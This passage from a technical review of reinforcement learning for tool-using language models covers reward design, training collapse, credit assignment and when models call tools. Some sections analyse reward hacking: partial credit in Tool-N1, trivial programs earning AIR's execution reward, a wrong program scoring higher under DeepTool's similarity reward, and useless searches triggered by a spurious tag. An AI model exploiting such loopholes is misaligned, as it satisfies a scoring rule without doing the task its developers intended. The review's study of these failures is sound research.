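Reinforcement learning beats imitation of the reasoning traces by only 0.53 points. Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of score varied by about half a point between runs of an evaluation, so the lead could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning did at least as well without reasoning traces from a stronger model, which may be the more useful result. The experiment also gives little support for using imitation as a first stage on these short tasks. ReTool's tasks were longer, and its model had to write working programs before it could earn a reward.

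Another test removed the reward's requirement that the model reason inside the right tags. The average score fell from 84.82 to 81.94, with most of the drop on questions from real users. This suggests that reasoning before a call helps, but the model may still have reasoned in some other form without the requirement. The test also covers only reasoning before a single response, since the model receives no new observation to reason about.

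Later models have caught up on these tasks without Tool-N1's training. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 83.9 for an unmodified Qwen3-4B on BFCL's single-turn tasks, and they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 84.9. On the multi-turn tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4 and Qwen3-4B only 22.7.

### Rewards for more than the right answer

All three projects kept their rewards simple. Longer tasks make simple rewards less informative, and developers can add several other kinds:

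| Kind of reward | What earns or loses reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | The answer or result | Exact match in Search-R1, +1 or −1 in ReTool |
| Format | Required tags and structure | Tool-N1's reasoning and call tags |
| Tool use | Whether calls are valid or run successfully | M2's penalty for malformed calls |
| Process | Behaviour at intermediate steps | M2's reward for well-structured reasoning |
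| Speed | Time taken to finish | M2's completion-time reward |

Every term added to the reward gives the model another way to earn reward without completing the task. Feng and colleagues left out a reward for code that runs, partly because a model could earn it with trivial programs. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their model already followed the format well.

Tool-N1 provides some evidence that partial rewards can hurt performance. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for the right reasoning format, even if the call was wrong, the average score fell from 84.82 to 83.74. It fell to 82.58 when they added another 0.2 for naming the right function. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without doing what the developers wanted.

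GRPO's normalization makes the problem worse. Suppose all four rollouts make a wrong call in the right format, but one of them names the right function. Their rewards are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantage is +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these are the same advantages as in the fragrance example, where one rollout really succeeded. With a reward of only 0 or 1, the model would have learned nothing from this group, which may be better in this case.

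*The MiniMax-M2 Series* argues that final correctness is not enough for long agent tasks. M2's trajectories can run to 192,000 tokens with thousands of intermediate actions, and a single score at the end says little about which of them helped. MiniMax therefore uses a composite reward at each step t:

r_t = α r_t^process + β r_t^speed + r_t^perf

The process term penalises malformed tool calls and language mixing, and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning. The performance term measures success at the task. The coefficients α and β set how much the other two terms count.

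The speed term is h(T_completion / T_baseline), where T_completion is the time the rollout took, T_baseline is a reference time, and h is a function that falls as the ratio rises. It rewards the model for running independent calls in parallel and would also discourage unnecessary ones. In Jin and colleagues' run of the fragrance question, the trained model found Spears's birthplace with its second search and then searched for McComb anyway. They describe this as self-verification, but a reward based only on the answer does not penalize the extra search.

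The formula as printed adds the speed reward to failed rollouts too, so if β were too large, a model could get a higher reward by giving up quickly. A rollout's time also depends on how busy the tools are, so two rollouts with identical steps may receive different rewards.

MiniMax calculates the advantage at step t by adding up the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory and subtracting a baseline B for the trajectory. Suppose a rollout has three steps: a malformed call with a reward of −0.2, a step with a reward of 0, and a final step that completes the task for a reward of 1. The sums are 0.8, 1 and 1. With a baseline of 0.9, the advantages are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, so training discourages the malformed call even though the rollout succeeded. With a baseline of 0.5, all three advantages would be positive, so training would still encourage the malformed call, though less strongly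 than the other steps.

MiniMax says that process rewards substantially improve its training, while partial rewards made Tool-N1 worse. These findings are compatible because the two systems differ in how long they wait for a score. Tool-N1 scores each response immediately, so partial credit mainly makes an already precise signal less precise. In a MiniMax-M2 trajectory, the final score may arrive thousands of actions after a mistake, so process rewards can provide feedback much sooner.

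### Each completion as one action

Search-R1 treats a rollout as a single sequence that only grows. But many agents run on software that deletes old reasoning, summarises the history or hands part of the task to another agent. M2's reinforcement learning accommodates all of these by separating the model's own output from everything else.

At step t, the state s_t is whatever the context contains. The action a_t is one whole completion, which may include reasoning, a tool call, a message to another agent or an instruction to shorten the context. Everything else belongs to the environment, including both the tools and the agent software. The environment returns an observation o_t and builds the next state:

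s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t)

The function f can be anything, from appending the result to the context to rewriting the entire history. Each pair (s_t, a_t) becomes a training example, so the model learns from the context it had when it wrote that completion. If the software deleted r1 before the model wrote r2, r1 is also absent from the example for r2. Observations need no special treatment, because they are part of the state and the trainer updates the model only on the action.

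The boundary also lets MiniMax train with agent software whose code it cannot see. The software sends its requests to a gateway, which records each context and completion.

Splitting trajectories into pairs can waste computation, because the trainer processes the same history again for every completion. In the earlier example with 1,250 new tokens per step, a trajectory of 20 calls ends with a context of 26,000 tokens. Processing its 20 completions separately would take about 266,500 tokens, roughly ten times as many. MiniMax avoids this by merging examples that begin with the same tokens and processing the shared part once. This saves the most computation when each step only adds to the history. If the software deletes reasoning between calls, the examples share only the text before the first deletion.

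MiniMax also replaces GRPO's clip. Suppose that one update doubles the probability of a rare token in a successful rollout from 0.01 to 0.02. Its ratio is now 2, so under GRPO with ε at 0.2 the token drops out of the next update on that batch. Lambert notes that such tokens may be important reasoning steps the model rarely takes. M2 uses a method called CISPO, which caps the ratio and uses it only as a weight:

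J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t sg(ρ̂_{i,t}) A_{i,t} log π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t}) ]

Here N is the total number of tokens in the group, ρ̂ is the ratio after capping, and sg means the trainer treats the weight as a constant. The rare token still contributes to the update, but the cap limits how much. Dividing by N scales every token's term by the same factor, whichever rollout it comes from.

Rollouts that use live tools can also take anywhere from seconds to hours. If the trainer used whichever rollouts finished first, its early batches would contain mostly short, easy tasks, and the hard ones would pile up later. If it processed them in order, one slow rollout would hold up everything behind it. MiniMax compromises with a window covering, for example, the first 30% of the queue. The trainer can take any finished rollout inside the window but none beyond it, and the window moves forward only as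 the rollouts at the front are used up.

MiniMax trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together, because training on agent tasks alone risks damaging the model's other abilities. Over successive stages it raises the share of agent and coding tasks, lengthens the maximum context and moves towards harder problems.

### Prompts that teach nothing

GRPO wastes computation on prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward, because they give no learning signal. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single-turn tool calls and Qwen3-4B on multi-turn ones, and in both cases up to 80% of the prompts had this problem. Filtering the data once before training doesn't solve it, since a prompt that is useful at first may become too easy as the model improves.

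The first remedy skips a prompt in the next pass through the data if every rollout for it was correct in each of the last k passes. Even k = 1 is fairly safe. For most of training, a prompt whose rollouts were all correct in one pass had more than an 80% chance of staying that way in the single-turn setting, and more than 90% in the multi-turn setting. Liu and colleagues describe the skipping as temporary, but their formula selects each pass's prompts from those in the previous pass, so a skipped prompt never returns. The rule also doesn't skip prompts the model always fails.

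An existing alternative, dynamic sampling, generates extra rollouts and discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Liu and colleagues found that this significantly increased training time, because the software has to generate a group before it can check whether the rewards are equal.

The second remedy reduces the computation needed to update the weights, which was three to five times what generating the rollouts required. Liu and colleagues explain that there are many updates because they split multi-step trajectories into single-step examples, and that generation takes little computation because the responses are much shorter than in mathematics. They therefore generate n rollouts but train on only m of them, choosing the set whose rewards differ most. If two of eight rollouts succeed and m is 4, the trainer keeps both successes and two of the six failures. This roughly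 halves the computation for the update while keeping the contrast between success and failure.

With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast in the single-turn setting and 2.6 times as fast in the multi-turn setting. A larger dataset also helped. On ACEBench, another test of tool calls, Qwen3-4B scored 65.4 before training and 66.0 after reinforcement learning on 2,600 examples. When Liu and colleagues trained it again from the start on 6,000 examples, it scored 77.5.

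Generating rollouts would take up a larger share of training time for an agent with live tools. Liu and colleagues' rollouts are single responses to recorded conversations, whereas one M2 rollout can take hours. Lambert likewise describes generation as the main bottleneck in training models that reason at length. Skipping a mastered prompt should therefore save much more for a live-tool agent than it does for Liu and colleagues, because it avoids the whole rollout. Training on only some of the rollouts should save less, because the software still has to generate all of them.

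## Instability and credit assignment in long trajectories

Reinforcement learning gets harder as a model makes more tool calls. Each call adds text the model did not write, and training can become unstable or collapse, as it eventually did when Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with GRPO. Each call also adds a decision, so a single reward at the end gives less information about which decisions were good.

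### How tool results destabilise training

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with Python. Training went smoothly when the model could write only one response, with at most one block of code. When it could run code, read the result and continue over several turns, its scores collapsed and its gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights, repeatedly spiked.

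They trace the collapse to improbable tokens. An interpreter's output can look unlike the text the model was trained on. Even with loss masking, that output stays in the model's context and makes its next-token predictions less certain. The model is then more likely to sample an improbable token, which joins the context and makes the text that follows even stranger. In one of their examples, the model's tokens are probable in the first turn and improbable in parts of the second and third, and the fourth turn is nonsense.

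Improbable tokens also cause larger updates. Xue and colleagues derive the size of the gradient at a single token, measured on the raw scores z that the model converts into probabilities:

‖∇_z J‖ = (m/n) · ρ · g · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ_j P(j)²)

Here m is the loss mask. As in GRPO's objective, n is the number of tokens the model wrote, ρ is the ratio of current to original probability, and A is the advantage. The factor g is 0 when the clip blocks the update and 1 otherwise. P(c) is the probability of the chosen token c, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

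If the model picks a token with probability 0.9 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, the square root is 0.14. If it picks a token with probability 0.01 and the alternative has 0.99, the square root is 1.40, so the unlikely token produces a gradient about ten times as large.

The ratio ρ can make this much worse. In a failed rollout, GRPO's clip does not limit ρ when a token's probability rises. A token sampled with probability 0.30 can reach a ratio of at most 3.3, because its probability cannot exceed 1, but a token sampled with probability 0.0001 reaches a ratio of 10 if an update raises its probability to 0.001. MiniMax's CISPO caps this ratio but leaves the square root unchanged.

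### Dropping trajectories with void turns

SimpleTIR leaves a whole rollout out of the training update if any of its turns is void. Xue and colleagues call a turn void if it contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The model may have stopped halfway through a program, for example, or repeated itself until it reached its length limit. The filter blocks the large gradients and avoids penalising sound early turns for a later breakdown. Without it, such penalties push the model back towards answering in one turn.

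The table shows each method's best score within 1,000 updates, since the runs without the filter were unstable.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B with Python | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn, but still train on the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |
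| SimpleTIR: leave out rollouts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The last two rows differ only in the filter, which adds 24.4 points on AIME 2024. Without it, a model given ordinary multi-turn training scores slightly below the 22.1 of a model trained without Python, so instability can cancel the whole benefit of the tool.

The evidence that the filter works is stronger than the evidence that improbable tokens cause the collapse. If they do cause it, masking them should help a lot, but masking raised the AIME 2024 score by only 2.5 points. Xue and colleagues argue that a good threshold is hard to find and that masking tokens does not correct faulty credit assignment. The filter may work largely because it does correct it.

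SimpleTIR trains a base model without example trajectories. At 32 billion parameters it scored 59.9 on AIME 2024, below the 67.0 of ReTool, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. The two scored almost the same on AIME 2025. Xue and colleagues argue that skipping the examples leads to more varied reasoning patterns. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label correct solutions from both models. By its labels, 38.0% of SimpleTIR's solutions and 25.8% of ReTool's included error correction.

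The filter needs a clear sign that a turn has failed. In mathematics, a turn without code or an answer has usually failed, but a customer-service agent may have good reason to send a message with neither a tool call nor a solution.

### Missed calls and fixed budgets

Some instability arises because the software fails to detect a tool call. In a common set-up, the software runs the model's code only after the model writes the marker that opens an output block. If the model omits that marker, the code doesn't run and the attempt ends early. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (AAAI 2026), Bai, Min and colleagues instead run the code once the model has written both the opening and closing markers of a Python block.

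They report the same shift in the text after tool results as Xue and colleagues, and add that it builds up as calls become more frequent. They address this by masking the tool output, but Xue and colleagues had already done that in the runs that collapsed, so masking alone may not be enough.

Bai and colleagues also blame a fixed limit on tool calls. In their example, the task is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. There are 466 divisible by 3 or 5, and 66 of those are divisible by both, so the answer is 400. A model with a low limit uses its one call to compute the 466, miscounts the 66 by hand as 65, and answers 401. A model trained with a high limit keeps writing programs after it has what it needs, ends by counting the multiples of 75, and answers 13.

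The ETIR method raises the limit on tool calls from two to three and then four during training. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 52.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 50.5 for ToRL, an earlier method that also trains a model to use Python. On AIME 2024 it scored 42.3, compared with 38.8 with two rounds of code, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of raising the limit gradually from the effect of having more calls.

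They observed that the share of programs that ran without errors rose for about 100 training steps and then fell steadily, even though rewards kept rising. Bai and colleagues found that code that fails to run can still help, because it prompts the model to revise its reasoning.

### When almost every answer calls a tool

Han, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AIR*, watched a collapse develop through the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

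H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

The entropy H is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 0.99. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on math problems with pictures and gave it up to 0.5 extra reward for running code successfully.

When the model never used code, entropy stayed within a normal range. With moderate use, entropy spiked occasionally but soon recovered. When nearly every output contained code, entropy climbed continuously, and training collapsed after about 750 steps. This fits Xue and colleagues' account, since more calls mean more unfamiliar text. But the runs also differed in how much reward the model earned for code, so the reward may have contributed.

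AIR limits the reward for using code based on how many rollouts in the group use it. It calculates this share separately for correct and incorrect answers, and gives the reward only while the relevant share is between a lower and an upper bound. Han and colleagues found that a high lower bound makes it hard for tool use to start, while a high upper bound speeds up learning but risks needless calls.

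AIR beat its starting model by an average of 6.1 points on six benchmarks. Most of that gain did not need code, since the same model trained with GRPO and no tools improved by about 4.8 points. That leaves roughly 1.3 points for everything AIR adds. Using code more often made little difference. A version that called code on most problems averaged 49.0, compared with 48.8 for one that called it on roughly one problem in eight.

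### Finding the wrong call

Neither the void-turn filter nor AIR's bounds separate the good calls in a rollout from the bad ones. In the earlier counting problem, suppose a model's first call correctly finds 466 numbers divisible by 3 or 5, and its second finds 66 divisible by both. The model should then subtract, but its third call counts the multiples of 75 instead, so it answers 13 and receives a reward of 0.

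If exactly one of the other three rollouts in the group succeeds, GRPO gives all three calls an advantage of −0.58, as in the fragrance example. SimpleTIR does the same, because all three turns contain complete code. If the third turn had broken off mid-program, SimpleTIR would have dropped the rollout, and none of its calls would have received credit or blame.

Turn-level rewards score each call separately. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge for agents that work with both speech and text. Suppose a judge gives 0.2 for each of the first two calls, which are useful, and −0.2 for the third, which is a mistake. If the trainer adds up the rewards from each call to the end, as MiniMax does, and uses a baseline of zero, the calls get +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The second call was correct,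 but the penalty for the third cancels its reward.

### Branching after a tool result

The trainer can also estimate which call mattered by trying the same situation twice. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, do this at points where the model is uncertain. They found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and more after a search than after Python. Their method, ARPO, spends part of its sampling budget there:

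1. For a budget of M rollouts, the model starts N from the beginning. The software records the entropy of the first k tokens of each.
2. After each tool result, the model writes k more tokens. The software calculates ΔH, the normalised change in entropy since the start.
3. It computes P = α + β·ΔH, where α is a base value and β sets how much entropy counts. If P exceeds a threshold, the rollout splits into several continuations from that point.
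4. Splitting stops when the M − N reserved rollouts are used up. If any are left over, the model starts them from the beginning.

In the counting problem, suppose the failed rollout splits after its second result, and the new branch subtracts correctly and answers 400. The other two rollouts in the group of four fail. The branch gets an advantage of +1.73 and the original gets −0.58. The first two calls are shared by both, so they get the average, +0.58, while the wrong third call keeps −0.58. Training now encourages the counts and discourages only the mistake, although no one scored any call directly.

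Dong and colleagues compared calculating these averages explicitly with using GRPO's ordinary objective, where shared tokens appear once in each rollout and their updates roughly average out. GRPO's objective gave higher and steadier rewards, so ARPO uses it.

On ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, ARPO beat GRPO for all three models they tested:

| Starting model | GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|
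| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.5 | 58.3 |

Qwen3 models were also trained on 1,000 hard search questions. On GAIA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 with ARPO and 32.0 with GRPO, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.7 with ARPO and 36.9 with GRPO. With 103 questions, each gain is seven more correct answers. The gain was consistent across models, but small enough that luck could account for part of it.

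ARPO also used about half as many tool calls as GRPO when training Qwen2.5-7B. A branch reuses the calls made before the split, so the extra rollout in the counting problem needs one new call instead of three.

The ablation that comes closest to isolating the effect of branching varied N, the number of rollouts started from the beginning, with the total number of rollouts, M, fixed at 16. Performance peaked at N = 8 and fell considerably at N = 16, where every rollout starts from the beginning, as in GRPO. A separate test varied the weight given to entropy and found that a moderate weight worked best. Neither test compares branching at uncertain points with branching at random ones, so some of the benefit may come from branching anywhere after a tool result.

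ARPO branches where the model is uncertain, although Xue and colleagues and Han and colleagues associate uncertainty with collapse. The two views are compatible if a short rise in uncertainty after a tool result reflects a real choice between next steps, while a rise that continues throughout training means the model is losing its ability to produce coherent text. Too much branching can still waste the sampling budget on a single path, so a later method, *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025), penalises repeated branching at consecutive uncertain calls.

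### Scoring one step at a time

DeepTool never has to divide a final reward among the calls. He and colleagues cut each expert trajectory into separate steps. For each step, the model receives the expert's history up to that point and writes its own reasoning and next action. It does this several times, and GRPO compares the attempts using this reward:

r = I · 2K / (|a| + |a*|)

I is 1 if the output has the right tags and 0 otherwise. K is the number of characters in the stretches that the model's action, a, shares with the expert's action, a*. An action identical to the expert's scores 1. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can reason in any way that leads to a program similar to the expert's.

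Suppose the expert solved the counting problem with two counts and a subtraction. At step 1, the model's count matches the expert's step well while the three other attempts match equally badly, so it gets +1.73. At step 2, one other attempt matches just as well and two do not, so the model's step gets +1.00. At step 3, the other three attempts subtract and match equally well, while the model counts the multiples of 75 and gets −1.73. The table compares these values with the other methods' values. The scales differ, so only the pattern within each row matters.

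| Method | First count (right) | Second count (right) | Third call (wrong) | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO or SimpleTIR | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | A final answer to check |
| Turn-level rewards | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | A judge for each turn |
| ARPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 | A second attempt from the same point |
| DeepTool | +1.73 | +1.00 | −1.73 | An expert trajectory |

DeepTool assigns credit precisely, but the model always continues from the expert's steps, as in supervised fine-tuning. At each piece of code in those steps, He and colleagues insert a failure with a 20% chance, but these failures only partly replace practice with the model's own mistakes.

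*InterleaveThinker* (2026) also trains on single steps, for tasks that mix text with generated images. One task can take more than 25 calls to an image generator, and training on whole trajectories took too much compute and left rewards too sparse. A critic model earns reward for judging each image accurately and for corrections that work.

On the seven benchmarks that He and colleagues also used to test retention, reinforcement learning raised DeepTool's average score from 43.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 48.6 for the model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 46.4 to 49.4 for the one based on Qwen3-4B. But the larger model's score fell from 68.1 to 64.0 on AMC 2023, and the smaller model's fell from 35.0 to 30.0 on AIME 2025, although He and colleagues call the improvement across their stages monotonic.

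These comparisons measure the effect of the reinforcement learning stage as a whole. They can't show that step rewards work better than a final reward, because that would require a second model trained on the same problems with only its final answers rewarded.

### How a model can game a process reward

Process rewards can be hacked, as Tool-N1's partial credit seems to have been. DeepTool rewards a program for resembling the expert's. If the expert's program is `print(9/5)`, the wrong program `print(5/9)` shares 8 of its 10 characters and scores 0.8. The correct program `print(1.8)` shares only 7 and scores 0.7, so training would favor the wrong program.

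AIR rewards code that runs, which Feng and colleagues deliberately avoided in ReTool. A rollout with the right format and a wrong answer gets 0.5, and it can get another 0.5 for successful execution by running a trivial program, such as one that prints the number 1. When all four rollouts in a group are wrong and only one gets this extra reward, that rollout has an advantage of +1.73 for a useless call. AIR's bounds on the share of rollouts using code can withhold the execution reward when that share is too low or too high, but they do not test whether the code helped.

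Rewarding the model only when its answer is correct would close this loophole, but when Han and colleagues tried that, the model rarely used code. ARPO makes a similar compromise, adding 0.1 to the reward if a correct rollout used both search and Python. A model could still earn the bonus with an unnecessary search, but only if its answer is correct.

Bai and colleagues' results suggest another drawback. Their model improved while more of its programs failed, so a reward for clean execution would have discouraged a change that accompanied better answers. A judge model avoids such mechanical rules but may reward a turn that only looks like progress. ARPO's branching has an advantage here because almost all of its credit comes from final answers.

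### From mathematics to other subjects

Most of these models were trained on mathematics or search and then tested on the same kind of task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to use Python on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects too. Their method, TGRL, gives each rollout +1 or −1 for its answer and between −1 and +1 for the format of its tool calls. The model ends every task by calling an answer tool, so the stop signal is the same in every subject.

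A revised version from January 2026, called RITE, uses Dr. GRPO to train the model to repeat a loop of planning, acting and reflecting. In a chemistry problem, the model might plan to find the pressures of three gases, calculate them in Python, and then reflect on whether they give the required equilibrium constant. If they don't, it can make a new plan.

The evidence of transfer comes from the first version. These scores are averages over GPQA (science), TheoremQA (applying theorems), and WebInstruct questions on several subjects.

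| Model | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without tools | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 prompted to use Python | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| SimpleTIR | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| TGRL | 53.2 | 62.0 |

Prompting the untrained models to use Python lowers their scores, but training on mathematics raises their scores well above those of the versions without tools. Most of the gain does not depend on TGRL's design. SimpleTIR, which trained on similar problems with the same turn limits, scores within 1.1 points of TGRL at the smaller model size and within 2.7 at the larger.

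Chen and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on WebInstruct questions in mathematics, physics, business, philosophy and biology. After training, it took more turns but wrote shorter responses in every subject, and its accuracy rose. They conclude that it learned a way of using tools that does not depend on the subject. But the table includes no model trained on the same mathematics without Python, so the scores cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from the mathematics training improving the model's general reasoning.

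## Learning when to call a tool

A search or a piece of code can give a model something it lacks, repeat what it already knows, or mislead it. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much the tools help, as AIR's experiments with code showed.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how many tool calls are unnecessary. They collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at the GAIA benchmark and had a judge model label every step. According to these labels, 68% of the calls could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring one without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. An unnecessary call takes time to run and also adds computation to every later step, because its result stays in the context and the model has to process it again.

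### Similar accuracy, very different tool use

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how the examples in supervised fine-tuning affect tool use after reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, and gave it a Zoom tool that enlarges part of an image and a Code tool that runs Python. They built three sets of 2,000 example trajectories. The tool-using examples make one call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set. All three sets include the same 500 examples without tools and have roughly equal total token counts.

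Each model then went through the same reinforcement learning, with 32 GRPO updates, 512 questions per update and five rollouts per question. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. The table gives the results on 6,431 questions about images, charts and mathematics. The tool initiation rate is the share of attempts that contain at least one tool call.

| Examples | Stage | Accuracy, tools enabled | Accuracy, tools disabled | Tool initiation rate |
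|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After fine-tuning | 59.34 | 59.65 | 67.72 |
| Low | After reinforcement learning | 67.67 | 67.66 | 75.04 |
| Medium | After fine-tuning | 47.43 | 62.14 | 58.50 |
| Medium | After reinforcement learning | 67.66 | 70.56 | 20.82 |
| High | After fine-tuning | 43.45 | 63.52 | 50.60 |
| High | After reinforcement learning | 66.24 | 68.90 | 5.38 |

With tools enabled, the three models score within 1.5 points of one another, but they use tools on 75%, 21% and 5% of the questions. The High model became less likely to call a tool at all, but on the few questions where it did, it still made long chains of calls, averaging 6.3 per question.

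None of the three models scores higher with tools than without them. The Low model calls a tool on three-quarters of questions but scores the same without tools. The Medium and High models score nearly 3 points lower with tools. Before reinforcement learning, the High model scored 20 points lower with them, so training could raise its score by steering it away from tools.

### What outcome rewards do to tool use

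Hu and colleagues derive an equation for this effect. Take a single question, and let I be the probability that an attempt uses a tool. C is the accuracy of the attempts that use one, and D is the accuracy of those that don't. Overall accuracy is then:

A = IC + (1 − I)D

Suppose that training changes the probability p of each possible trajectory at the rate:

dp/dt = (R − A)p

Here R is 1 if the trajectory ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so correct trajectories become more likely and wrong ones less likely. To find how I changes, add up these rates over all the trajectories that use a tool. Their probabilities sum to I, and the probabilities of the correct ones sum to IC. This gives:

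dI/dt = IC − IA = I(C − A)

Substituting the formula for A turns C − A into (1 − I)(C − D), so:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one, and shrinks if they succeed less often. The change is fastest when the model uses a tool half the time. It stops when the model always or never uses one, because there is then nothing to compare.

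Suppose I = 0.5, C = 0.3 and D = 0.6. The initial rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075, so tool use starts to fall. The rate then changes because C and D change too. Among attempts that use a tool, correct ones gain probability at the expense of wrong ones, so dC/dt = C(1 − C), and D follows the same rule. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | C | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
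| 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The model becomes much better at using the tool while using it less, but its rate of tool use, I, levels off at a third. The probabilities of all correct trajectories grow at the same relative rate, so the share of correct trajectories that use the tool, IC/A, stays at 0.15/0.45 = 1/3. Once every attempt is correct, that share equals I.

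The equation correctly predicts that the High model's tool use would fall, but it fell much further than the equation suggests. We can check this roughly by treating the whole test as one question and assuming that the model's tool-free attempts were as accurate as its answers with tools disabled. Under those assumptions, attempts with a tool supplied about 28% of its correct answers before reinforcement learning, so its tool initiation rate should have settled near 28%. It fell to 5%, and to 0.12% in a run of 64 updates.

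The gap probably arises because the derivation is idealized. It treats each question separately and assumes that training adjusts the probability of every trajectory directly, in infinitely small steps. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that discourages a bad call on one chart may also discourage good calls on others. GRPO also normalises rewards within each group, clips its updates and samples only a few attempts per question. When the model uses a tool 5% of the time, 77% of groups of five contain no attempt with a tool, so they provide no evidence about whether a call would have helped.

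The equation also explains why useless calls can survive. If a call makes no difference to the answer, C equals D and I doesn't change. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such calls on purpose. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In one run they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number before every factual question. When they then put the tag before grade-school arithmetic problems, the share of attempts with a search rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so the extra searches were hard to detect from accuracy alone.

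A fall in tool use is just as hard to interpret. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that calls per question fell from about 0.63 to 0.10–0.12 during reinforcement learning, and presents this as a gain in efficiency. That may be right, but the High model's calls also fell sharply while its tools were still lowering its score.

### Why two measures of a tool's value can disagree

It is tempting to estimate C − D by subtracting a model's accuracy with tools disabled from its accuracy with tools enabled. These are different quantities, and they can even have opposite signs. C and D both come from runs with tools enabled, and the model itself decides which attempts count towards which. In this invented example, a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

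| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model calls the tool | 95% | 40% |
| Accuracy when it answers directly | 90% | 20% |
| Share of attempts with a call | 10% | 90% |

The tool helps on both kinds of question, but most of the attempts with a call are on hard questions, so over the whole test C is 45.5% and D is 83%, a difference of −37.5 points. If disabling the tool doesn't affect the accuracy of direct answers, the model scores 64.25% with the tool enabled and 55% without it, a gain of 9.25 points. The equation correctly predicts that tool use will grow because it applies to each question separately, where C − D is +5 or +20 points. Hu and colleagues warn that the accuracy of tool-using attempts, pooled over a test, is not a causal estimate of the tool's benefit.

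Enabling tools can also change the model's answers to questions on which it never calls one, because it adds tool descriptions to the prompt. On ChartQA, one of the five benchmarks in PRIOR, the High model called a tool on 2.2% of questions and scored 2.08 points lower with tools enabled. For the calls to explain the whole drop, the model would have had to go from right to wrong on nearly every question where it made one, so the longer prompt probably caused some of the drop.

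Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate these effects. They run each question with and without the tool and sort the changes into four groups:

- wrong answers that become right after a call
- wrong answers that become right without a call
- right answers that become wrong after a call
- right answers that become wrong without a call

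Ma and colleagues followed two vision-language models through reinforcement learning with a tool for cropping and enlarging images. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models ran without the tool. The difference in accuracy between runs with and without the tool equals the gains from using it minus the losses. Training reduced the losses but did little to help the models use the tool to correct answers they got wrong on their own. They conclude that the models learned to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them". The study covered only this one tool, which may add less than search or Python does.

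### Reasoning before each call

The three sets of examples in PRIOR have similar total lengths, so the sets with more calls have less reasoning before each one. That reasoning averages 623 tokens in the Low set, 302 in the Medium set and 161 in the High set. Hu and colleagues suspected that the High examples taught the model to make calls without teaching it what each call was for.

One of their chart questions, which asks for a percentage of a company's total revenue, shows how this can go wrong. The model trained on the full High set mistakes the 4G revenue, 540, for the total and passes it to Python, which divides by it without raising an error. A model trained on High examples with longer reasoning before the call first adds up the revenue from all four generations of mobile technology to get 815, and its code then gives the right percentage.

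To build the training set for that second model, Hu and colleagues ranked the High examples by their average reasoning per call. They kept the top of the ranking for each tool, along with some examples without tools, until they had about a quarter of the original training tokens. That left 320 of the 2,000 examples. They trained on these for four passes instead of one, so that the model still saw about as many tokens in total, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. They also tried several other selections from the High set:

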